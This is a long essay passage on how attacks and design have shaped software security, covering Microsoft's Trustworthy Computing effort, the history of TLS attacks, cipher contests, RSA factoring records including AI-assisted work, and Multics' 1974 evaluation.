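Microsoft had begun to improve before Code Red. Michael Howard, an engineer who worked on the effort, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that a small team was already advising product groups in 2001 but could not keep up. He says Code Red and Nimda led some customers to reconsider using IIS, and prompted the engineers behind Microsoft's C++ compiler to look for defences the compiler could add to programs automatically. That autumn the group building .NET, a new platform for web services, paused development to train its staff and hunt for flaws. In December Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman.

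On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. When new features competed with security, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". Microsoft wanted businesses to depend on .NET, and Gates argued in the memo that they would refuse if they did not trust its software.

Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as an example of good work, and The Register replied that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get that change. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes an analyst with a similar complaint, that Microsoft had for years patched whichever program was in trouble without reconsidering its basic architecture. If these critics were right, attacks did push Microsoft to act, but only after customers had put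 up with a great many of them.

After the memo, work on Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt" during a month of security training, according to ESJ's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). TechSpective's *The business world owes a lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014) reports that Microsoft trained nearly 10,000 developers. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004, turned on the firewall by default, encouraged users to accept automatic updates and added defences such as non-executable memory.

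### The Security Development Lifecycle

The emergency reviews of 2002 became a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* dates senior management's approval to about 2004. Lipner and Howard (2005) explain in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the SDL became mandatory for software that handles personal data, connects to a network or runs in an organisation, while games for very young children were exempt.

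Suppose a team is building a program that opens pictures from the internet. At the requirements stage, the company's central security group assigns the team an adviser, who stays with it until release. The adviser helps set the security goals and the conditions the program must meet before it ships.

During design, the team lists every point where an outsider can supply data, which together form the attack surface, and turns off by default any feature that most users will not need. It then builds a threat model for each component, recording what the component protects, how an attacker could reach it, how likely harm is and what would prevent it. For the picture program, the team would probably single out the code that reads the file, since a stranger may have written the file.

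While writing the code, programmers follow rules for avoiding dangerous routines, such as the unchecked ones that the Morris worm exploited. They run tools that scan the code for known kinds of mistakes, feed malformed files to the program and review each other's work. Once the program is complete and outside users are testing it, the whole team stops for a "security push", a period of review that also covers code carried over from earlier versions.

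The central team carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the software is completed. It re-examines bugs that the developers had dismissed as harmless, checks the program for flaws recently reported in similar products and, for major releases, tries to break in. After release, engineers investigate each reported flaw and ask why the process missed it. They may then extend the scanning tools or review a whole section of the program.

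That last step resembles Böhme's proposal to treat each successful attack as a counterexample. But Lipner and Howard write that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security", and Microsoft's security team ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of the lifecycle. If the final penetration test of a finished product finds many bugs, the developers are supposed to return to the earlier stages as well as fix those bugs. Years of attacks had led Microsoft to much the same view as the advocates of secure design.

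### Fewer security bulletins

In 2004 Microsoft published before-and-after counts of its security bulletins, the notices that accompany patches. The Windows figures include only bulletins Microsoft rated critical or important.

| Product | Before | After | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
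| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

IIS, the target of Code Red, also improved. Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the Windows Server 2003 version in its first two years, and it covered a component that was off by default.

Bulletins are an imperfect measure because one bulletin can cover several flaws and Microsoft decides how to group them. Microsoft reported that individual Windows vulnerabilities fell by 63 per cent over the first year, compared with 78 per cent when counting bulletins. Windows Server 2003 also had few users at first, so outsiders may have searched it for flaws less than its predecessor. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the safer server systems would take several years to reach even half of the installed base.

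The SQL Server comparison avoids that problem because it follows one product. Service Pack 3 came out in the same month as Slammer, when researchers had more reason than usual to examine SQL Server, yet the number of bulletins still fell. It might have fallen somewhat anyway, since a service pack adds little new code and people had been removing flaws from the old code. Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims. But the decline was large and appeared in three products, so the reviews probably removed a substantial number of flaws.

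James Forshaw, an outside researcher, has studied Windows since about the time of the memo. In Microsoft's anniversary collection, he says exploitable bugs are "definitely harder" to find than they were 20 years earlier, but adds that the growing complexity of software has created more places to look.

### Why the worms became rare

Large Windows worms became much less common after Sasser, which spread in the spring of 2004. The main exception of the next decade was Conficker, which began spreading in late 2008 and infected millions of machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before the worm appeared.

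Fewer flaws are only one possible reason for the decline. Blaster needed a vulnerable machine to accept an unsolicited message, and a firewall blocks such messages even when the software behind it is flawed. Datamation's *Stakes are high for Vista security* notes that Windows had a firewall before Service Pack 2, but many users were unaware of it because it was off. Home routers also block unsolicited connections, and people bought them mainly to share a broadband line. Microsoft turned on the firewall partly in response to the worms, but routers would have protected many households even if the company had done nothing.

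Automatic updates slowly reduced the number of machines that an old exploit could infect. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a researcher said that a large group of users still ran the original Windows XP without installing patches.

Attackers' motives also changed. Blaster brought its author no obvious income, and a court sentenced the author of one variant to 18 months in prison. Criminals who wanted money had good reason to avoid the attention that a fast-spreading worm attracts. They could use phishing, which tricks people into revealing their passwords, or exploit other companies' software, such as Adobe's Flash player. Firewalls do little against either method because the victim opens the message or visits the page.

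The decline in worms is weaker evidence for the lifecycle than the bulletin counts are, because a machine with a firewall and current patches could avoid most worms even if its software had as many undiscovered flaws as before.

### Who pays for insecurity

Microsoft's customers suffered from insecure software for years before the company halted Windows development. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* helps to explain the delay through an economic argument based on cash machine fraud in different countries. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson concludes that problems are likely wherever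 the party able to protect a system does not bear the loss when protection fails.

Software companies had another reason to neglect security. A platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, so a company that enters early can take most of the market. The company also needs to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson therefore considers it "perfectly rational" in many such markets to ship a product quickly and fix it in later versions.

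The worms changed this calculation when they began to cost Microsoft money. Microsoft did not pay the roughly $5.7 million that the 19 universities spent on Blaster, but it lost sales when a customer abandoned IIS or refused to adopt .NET. Those lost sales explain the timing of the memo better than the number of attacks does, since viruses had been troubling Microsoft's users for years.

Users also had weak incentives. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but hardly $1 to stop others using it to attack Amazon. Code Red did little direct harm to most of the machines it infected, so their owners had little reason to act quickly. A default firewall and automatic updates moved much of the work of protecting computers from their owners to Microsoft.

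Anderson also explains why a motivated company would have to do more than look for bugs one at a time. In his example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, and so has about a 99 per cent chance of missing the attacker's bug. (Anderson says the defender finds 100,000, ten times what these assumptions imply, but the argument holds either way.) One solution is a structural defence, such as a new compiler that removes stack overflows, which is Anderson's example. The worms had prompted Microsoft's compiler engineers to work on the same problem.

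### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. The worm exploited a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing service. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw and kept it for its own operations until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, 59 days before the outbreak.

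Anderson had described the agency's motive 16 years earlier. An American official who reports a Windows flaw protects 250 million Americans, but one who keeps it secret can spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and gets the credit for successful operations. The hospitals that later lost access to their files had no part in the decision to keep the flaw secret.

WannaCry also helps distinguish between the explanations for the decline in worms. The flaw had survived 15 years of Microsoft's reviews, so the lifecycle had not removed every serious vulnerability from old code. The worm did its worst damage inside organisations, where computers often accept file-sharing connections from one another and administrators delay updates to test them. An old-fashioned worm could still spread where firewalls and prompt patching were missing, which suggests that those two measures had been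 preventing many outbreaks. Windows 10, the newest version, largely escaped, partly because the exploit did not target it.

### The breach of 2023 and the second overhaul

By the 2020s Microsoft was also running email and other services for its customers, and attackers no longer needed a flaw in Windows to carry out a serious intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel created to study major incidents, describes one such case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board found that a group linked to China had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which let the group forge tokens and open other people's mailboxes. It read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

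Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had intended to retire it in March 2021. But it stopped replacing keys by hand that year after a large outage, and had not finished an automatic system. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion in a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. When the board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

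The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and advised the company's leaders to consider putting new features aside until they had made substantial security improvements. It also quoted Gates's 2002 memo on choosing security over features.

The finding hardest to reconcile with the claim that attacks produce security is that there had been earlier warnings. Investigators link the same group to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, every other major cloud provider had worked to address this kind of attack in the design of its systems, and Microsoft had not done enough. Microsoft had learned from the worms to write programs more carefully, but guarding signing keys for a service it ran itself required different precautions.

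Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the breach, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months. That is about 31,000 person-years, compared with roughly 800 if 10,000 developers spent a month on security in 2002. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* nevertheless rejects Microsoft's description of the project as the largest in history, because this time the company did not halt development of its main products.

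Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed five of 28 objectives as nearly complete and 12 as well advanced. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, the remaining ten had made less progress.

Some of the completed work directly addresses the failures of 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has isolated 98.7 per cent of credentials that could otherwise cross between separate parts of its systems, removed 1.4 million unused applications, and extended phishing-resistant login to 99.97 per cent of user-device pairs. These measures should give intruders fewer ways in, but the figures do not show whether intrusions have become rarer. The record number of patches in 2026 does not show this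 either, since it partly reflects more intensive searching for flaws. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email, and in July 2025, 20 months into the initiative, attackers got past Microsoft's first repairs to SharePoint.

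## Web encryption from SSL to TLS 1.3

Nobody can order everyone who works on web encryption to stop and look for flaws, as Bill Gates could with the Windows developers, because many companies write browsers and servers. Their software must all follow a common protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. For about 20 years, engineers released versions of the protocol, researchers broke them, and engineers patched them. Researchers attacked drafts of TLS 1.3 before its release in 2018, so this case allows a comparison of attacks before and after release.

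### How a browser and a server agree on a secret

Netscape released the protocol in 1995 as Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, later took it over and renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS). The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008.

When a customer opens a bank's website in a café, TLS should stop anyone on the network from reading or changing the traffic, and it should prove that the browser has reached the bank. The connection begins with a handshake in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one and sends a certificate. In the certificate, a company that the browser trusts confirms which public key belongs to the bank.

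The two machines then need a shared secret. With RSA, the browser makes up a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. Only the server can decrypt it, as long as nobody else can find the two primes whose product is part of that key. With Diffie–Hellman, each side sends a number derived from a private random value, then combines the number it receives with its own private value to get the same secret. The server signs its number so that the browser knows who sent it.

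After the handshake, both sides cut the traffic into records and encrypt each one with keys derived from the secret. They also add an authentication code, a short tag that reveals whether anyone has altered the record.

### Reading encrypted records without the key

Early versions of TLS mostly used block ciphers, which encrypt a fixed number of bytes at a time (16 for AES, the most common one today). To stop identical blocks from looking identical once encrypted, TLS mixed each block with the previous encrypted one:

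Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is a block of the message, Cᵢ is its encrypted form, E is the cipher, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, so combining with the same block twice restores the original. The first block of a record has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value. RDV Live from Tokyo's *43 other attacks on TLS* (2020) explains that TLS originally used the last encrypted block of the previous record for this, which an eavesdropper had already seen.

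In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo exploited this in an attack called BEAST. They targeted a login cookie, the string a browser sends with each request to show that the user has logged in. To test whether a secret block Pᵢ equals a guess G, an attacker who knows the next starting value V gets a script in the victim's browser to send G ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ V. The two copies of V cancel out, and the encrypted result matches Cᵢ only if the guess is right. Guessing all 16 bytes of a block at once is infeasible, so the attacker shifts the cookie until only one byte of the block is unknown, then finds that byte in at most 256 guesses.

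TLS 1.1 had solved the problem in 2006 by giving every record an unpredictable starting value, but five years later most sites still used TLS 1.0. Browser makers added a workaround that sent one byte in its own record, which changed the starting value before an attacker could use it. Many sites switched to RC4, which does not encrypt in blocks, but it had weaknesses too, and the IETF banned it from TLS in 2015.

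Rizzo and Duong's next attack, CRIME, exploited compression in 2012. Compression shortens a message by replacing repeated text. If an attacker makes the browser include a guess at the cookie in a request, a correct guess repeats part of the real cookie and the request shrinks slightly. Encryption hides a message's content but not its length, so the attacker can see the change. Browser makers turned TLS compression off. In 2013 other researchers used the same method against the compression that websites apply to their pages, which TLS does not control.

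Lucky Thirteen, published by Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson in 2013, exploited the order in which TLS protected each record. TLS computed the authentication code first, then padded the record to fill its last block, then encrypted everything. A server therefore had to remove the padding before it could check whether anyone had tampered with the record, and the time this took depended slightly on the padding. An attacker could recover text by altering records and timing the error messages. The TLS 1.2 standard describes this timing difference as too small to exploit. Programmers responded to the attack by rewriting the check to take the same time in every case. In 2016 a researcher found that the fix in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, had introduced a new leak of the same kind.

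### A coding error in OpenSSL

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that implements TLS, and not in the protocol itself. *RFC 7457* (Bortzmeyer, 2015) separates these two kinds of flaw. TLS had an optional "heartbeat", in which one side sends a short message, states its length and gets the message back. The heartbeat standard required programs to discard any message whose stated length was too large, but OpenSSL did not check the length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, including passwords and private keys.

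Heartbleed was one more memory error in C, and the repair was a length check that fixed only that error. Within days an intruder used Heartbleed to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency. Researchers discovered all eight attacks described here, and of these Heartbleed has the best-documented criminal use.

### Old options that nobody removed

The remaining four attacks relied on features that engineers had kept for older machines. Some servers failed to answer when a browser offered a new version of TLS, so browsers tried again with older ones. Tripwire's *My TLS Rant* describes how an attacker could block each attempt until the browser offered a version weak enough to break. POODLE, which three Google researchers published in October 2014, forced browsers back to SSL 3.0, whose authentication code did not cover the padding. The attacker replaced the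 padding with a copy of a block containing part of a cookie. The server accepted the altered record about once in 256 tries, and each acceptance revealed one byte. Recovering a 16-byte cookie would take about 4,096 requests on average.

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in products sold abroad, so SSL included deliberately weak options with 512-bit keys. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but the options stayed in the software. In the FREAK attack of March 2015, an attacker between browser and server asked the server for a weak RSA key, and a coding error made some browsers accept it although they had not requested one. Factoring such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Two months later, Logjam forced connections using Diffie–Hellman key exchange onto similarly weak keys, without needing an error in the browser. The server signed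 its Diffie–Hellman values but not the name of the chosen option, so an attacker could swap a strong option for a weak one and the signature remained valid.

The DROWN attack, published in March 2016, exploited servers that still accepted SSL 2.0, which browsers had long since abandoned. If a server used the same RSA key for SSL 2.0 and TLS, an attacker could record a TLS connection and use the server's replies to SSL 2.0 messages to decrypt it. "DROWN: Breaking TLS Using SSLv2" estimated that a third of all encrypted websites were vulnerable and that one attack cost about $440.

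DROWN built on a method Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998 that uses a server's reactions to malformed messages to gradually reveal an RSA-encrypted secret. The IETF had kept this use of RSA and tried to hide the reactions. According to a correction in the *RFC Errata*, the repair in TLS 1.0 removed the revealing error messages but introduced a timing leak, which TLS 1.2 addressed. In 2017 researchers found that versions of the 1998 attack still worked against Facebook and PayPal.

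| Attack | What it exploited | Immediate response | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST, 2011 | Predictable starting values | Point fix in browsers | Drops this way of chaining blocks |
| CRIME, 2012 | Compression before encryption | Feature turned off | Has no compression |
| Lucky Thirteen, 2013 | Padding outside the authentication code | Point fix in each library | Encrypts and authenticates in one operation |
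| Heartbleed, 2014 | Missing length check in OpenSSL | Point fix | No bearing on coding errors |
| POODLE, 2014 | Fallback to SSL 3.0 | SSL 3.0 turned off | Adds a signal that exposes forced fallback |
| FREAK, 2015 | Weak export RSA keys and a browser error | Point fix, then weak keys turned off | Drops RSA for sharing secrets |
| Logjam, 2015 | Weak export Diffie–Hellman and a partial signature | Short keys rejected | Signs the whole handshake up to that point |
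| DROWN, 2016 | SSL 2.0 on the same key as TLS | SSL 2.0 turned off | Drops RSA for sharing secrets |

Several of these weaknesses had been known for years. Besides the fix in TLS 1.1 and Bleichenbacher's paper, David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had pointed out in 1996 the gap that Logjam later exploited, and John Kelsey had described leaks through compression in 2002. Companies did not change working systems in response to published theory, but they often did within weeks of a demonstration that stole a cookie. This supports the claim that attacks drive repair, although researchers carried out the attacks and most users lost nothing.

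### Breaking the drafts of TLS 1.3

*Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) describes the history up to TLS 1.2 as a cycle of "design-release-break-patch". For TLS 1.3, the IETF adopted "design-break-fix-release". Paterson and van der Merwe link the change to better tools for analysing protocols, closer involvement of academics and different incentives. Researchers who break a protocol already in use can expect more attention than those who comment on a draft, so the IETF had to give them a reason to analyse drafts, for instance by waiting for their results.

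Work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014 and went through 28 drafts. A team including van der Merwe modeled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches the possible sequences of messages for one that violates a stated security property. The team then added a feature the IETF was considering, which let a server ask users to prove their identity later in a connection. Tamarin found that an attacker running one server could relay messages so that a victim's signature, meant for the attacker's server, convinced a different server that the attacker was the victim. The IETF changed the design, and no user ever ran the vulnerable version. Other teams proved properties of later drafts, and in February 2016 researchers and engineers held a workshop on whether the protocol was ready.

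Testing before release also showed that some servers rejected the new version number and that devices inspecting network traffic cut off connections that did not resemble TLS 1.2, according to Feisty Duck's *Does TLS have to change constantly to make it future proof*. The designers therefore made TLS 1.3 look more like TLS 1.2. They also had browsers send meaningless version numbers, a technique called GREASE, so that servers that did not ignore unfamiliar values would fail early and their makers would notice.

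*TLS 1.2 Update for Long-term Support* (Gutmann, 2016) proposed repairing TLS 1.2 rather than replacing it, for systems whose owners cannot install a patch "every time a new attack on standard TLS appears". Industrial equipment often runs for decades, so the concern about constant patching was reasonable. But a repaired TLS 1.2 would have kept more of the old design than a new protocol would.

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, and researchers have found problems since. Later that year a team showed that an attacker running code on a server's hardware could sometimes force a connection down to TLS 1.2 and then use Bleichenbacher's method against it. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described Selfie, an attack on machines that share a secret in advance and can act as either browser or server. The attacker reflects a machine's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself. The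 published proofs had not covered a machine playing both roles. In 2020 a coding error in a library called wolfSSL let attackers impersonate any TLS 1.3 server to programs that used the library. A proof about a protocol does not cover the code that implements it. The code is covered only if programmers verify it too, as the makers of the seL4 operating-system kernel did with theirs.

TLS 1.3 also has a weakness that its designers knowingly accepted. To save time, a returning browser can send data with its first message. An attacker can replay that data, so websites should not use this option for payments.

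None of these findings lets an eavesdropper read ordinary web traffic when both sides run correct TLS 1.3 code. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) cites the protocol's "comprehensive security proofs" as one reason for the requirement. Aviram was one of the discoverers of DROWN. TLS 1.3's eight-year record isn't conclusive, since BEAST appeared 12 years after TLS 1.0. But researchers now have better tools and examine TLS far more closely than they did in 1999.

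Early analysis was only partly responsible for TLS 1.3's success. The designers knew what to remove because researchers had spent 20 years breaking earlier versions. Adoption was also faster because browser makers wanted TLS 1.3's quicker connection setup. The ciphers inside TLS show more clearly what attacks before release can achieve by themselves.

### Ciphers chosen by public contest

In 1997 the US standards institute NIST invited cryptographers to submit designs for a new encryption standard and asked everyone to attack the submissions. Entrants had a strong motive to break their rivals' designs. Of the 15 candidates, Deutsche Telekom's was broken at the conference where its designers presented it, and researchers found weaknesses in others over the following year. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000 and published it as AES in 2001. A 2011 attack on its 128-bit version takes about 2^126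 steps, compared with 2^128 to try every key, which makes no practical difference.

Cryptographers can also attack deliberately weakened versions of a cipher to see how much security margin the full version has. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers test versions with fewer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on one of these reduced versions. The attack does not affect AES as people use it.

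NIST opened a similar contest in 2016 for post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break both RSA and Diffie–Hellman. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in an experiment, but only together with an ordinary key exchange, so nobody depended on it. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) cites SIKE as an example of a contest eliminating a weak design before it reaches real systems.

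SIKE had also survived more than four years of public review, which shows that a design may look secure only because the right specialist has not yet examined it. HAWK, a digital signature scheme in a later NIST contest, had survived two years. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. This cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it. CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* reports that its keys would have to double in size, which removes much of its appeal.

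### Moving to longer RSA keys before anyone broke the old ones

Many website certificates still rely on RSA for signing messages. The company behind RSA once offered prizes of up to $200,000 for factoring numbers like those in RSA keys, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Researchers factored the 768-bit number in that title in 2009. They estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder to factor and advised people to stop using keys of that length within a few years. Browser makers and certificate companies required keys of at least 2,048 bits for website certificates valid beyond 2013.

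The effort of the best published factoring method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. The formula leaves out a correction term, so the ratios below are approximate.

| Length of N | Effort compared with 896 bits | Publicly factored |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 | February 2020 |
| 862 bits | 0.4 | 3 September 2026 |
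| 896 bits | 1 | September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | No |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | No |

Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit number, which *New RSA number factored* (Cook) rates as equivalent to a 74-bit key for a cipher like AES. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced the 896-bit result. Weis had used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors, and *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. At the ratio in the table, a 1,024-bit key would take around 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 processors, and a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years.

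In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two further results on 1,024-bit RSA keys. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two AI agents reduced the computing needed to forge one signature from 1,380 core-years to 391, mainly through better code. The attack first requires the signing service to answer about four billion chosen requests, and the test used simulated equipment. The other result would reduce the computing needed to factor each further key by a factor of about 30, after a shared preparation that takes about as much computing as breaking one key. Nobody has yet implemented it. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

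Website certificates had therefore moved to longer keys almost 13 years before these results. The early move was possible because researchers had attacked shorter keys and could calculate how much harder the longer ones would be to break. Researchers can't make such forecasts for ordinary software, because breaking a small program tells them little about when somebody will break a large one.

Such a forecast fails if someone finds a better method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies withheld the details. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to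 speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The joint statement makes the claim about attacks in almost the same words: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Yet the affected methods had earned that trust and were flawed all along. Surviving attacks is evidence of security only against the kinds of attackers who have tried. The replacements face the same scrutiny. In November, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes that attack as far beyond any practical computation.

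*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption, but the history of TLS and of the contests supports the argument. Researchers exposed weak designs as effectively as criminals could have, and when they did so early enough, engineers could replace the designs before anyone lost data. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the new weaknesses to the government before announcing them, and both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027.

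## Multics and seL4, secured by design before the attacks

The designers of Multics, a 1960s operating system, and seL4, an operating-system core from the 2000s, tried to make their systems secure before anyone attacked them. Unlike the designers of TLS 1.3, they had no long record of broken versions to learn from. The two systems are therefore a good test of the view that security comes from design.

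### The case against patching

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel of specialists how to do this safely. The panel concluded in its report, James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), that security had to be "designed into a system from its inception". Commercial designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident, so they added security checks piecemeal, with no overall model. Nobody could then tell where checks were missing, and the panel saw "no way to make local patches" that would compensate for this.

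The panel also doubted the value of "tiger teams", an early name for red teams. Every tiger team it knew of had broken in. Fixing the flaws a team finds does not show that no others remain, and if a team finds nothing, "the security state of the system is unknown". McGraw later criticized "penetrate-and-patch" for similar reasons.

Instead, the panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data. The monitor must be impossible to tamper with, impossible to bypass, and small enough to prove correct.

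The panel was probably too pessimistic about ordinary software. Aspen Digital cites scans by the security company Veracode in which the share of applications without a major flaw rose from under a quarter in 2010 to over half. But the panel had a stricter standard in mind, because a spy with an account on the machine needs only one flaw.

### How Multics worked

Multics began in 1965 as a plan for a "computer utility", a large machine that many customers would share, including some with reasons to spy on each other. It divided memory into segments, each with its own permissions, and the processor was supposed to check those permissions at every access. It sorted programs into eight protection rings, numbered 0 to 7. Ring 0 held the core of the operating system, and each ring further out had fewer privileges. An ordinary user's program ran in ring 4 and could enter ring 0 only through entry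 points called gates, which checked any data the program passed in.

The designers of Multics wrote most of it in PL/I. A PL/I programmer must give every string of text a maximum length, and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. The hardware stopped any program that ran off the end of a segment, and it prevented data from being run as code. Multics had this non-executable memory some 30 years before Microsoft added it to Windows, and no worm had prompted it. The stack also grew in the opposite direction from the stacks of most later machines, so an overflow hit unused memory instead of the return address. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics flaws.

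### The 1974 evaluation

The Air Force considered Multics for the Pentagon and proposed a project to strengthen it. Honeywell, which sold the system, declined at first because it thought Multics was already secure enough. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two Air Force officers who had worked on Multics at MIT, then set out to prove Honeywell wrong. They aimed to find one flaw in the hardware, one in the software and one in the operating procedures.

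To test the hardware, they wrote a program that tried one security-sensitive operation every minute. No component failed in 1,100 hours, but the program exposed a sequence of instructions that skipped the permission check. Engineers had introduced the error while modifying the machine at MIT and then made the same change at every other site.

One of the three software flaws came from an attempt to make the system faster. The design allowed privileged code to run only in ring 0, but switching rings was slow, so engineers moved the module that handles program errors into the users' ring and let it keep its privileges. The module relied on an address that the user could set, so an attacker could make the processor jump to any instruction in privileged code.

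Another flaw was in the gates. An attacker could pass a gate an address that changed after its first use, so the gate checked a harmless location and ring 0 then wrote to a protected one. MIT responded with a point fix that banned that type of address.

These flaws let the officers pose as any user, copy the password file and erase their tracks. They also planted a trap door, a hidden way in, that opened only for a caller who supplied a 72-bit password. A tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 75,000 years on average to find it. The officers planted another, harmless trap door that Honeywell unknowingly shipped to the Pentagon. Nobody noticed it until about a year after the published report had hinted at it.

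The officers conservatively estimated that the work took 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time. Honeywell's next machine enforced the rings in hardware, which blocked the software attacks. Karger and Schell then found a new flaw in the machine's software and exploited it in under five hours, and Honeywell took six months to identify the cause.

Multics was clearly not secure, despite its good design. But most of the flaws appeared where engineers had broken the design's rules, and Karger and Schell judged Multics significantly better than its competitors. They thought it was safe enough if every user had at least a Secret clearance, and that it was a suitable base for a system rebuilt around a small, provable kernel.

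Honeywell strengthened Multics after the evaluation and shipped the improvements to every customer. The Air Force began work on the provable kernel but ended the project in August 1976. Schell (1979) wrote a passage in the voice of a foreign spy who is relieved that the Americans, who have developed a solution, "recently discontinued work on this technology".

In 2002, Karger and Schell still considered Multics more secure than most commercial systems. They noted that the security module and example policy of SELinux, a hardened version of Linux, took up 1,767 kilobytes, while the entire ring 0 of Multics took up 628 in 1973. But they had helped build Multics, so they were not neutral judges, and they compared features and size rather than break-ins. Far fewer people have attacked Multics than have attacked Windows or Linux.

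### What seL4's proof covers

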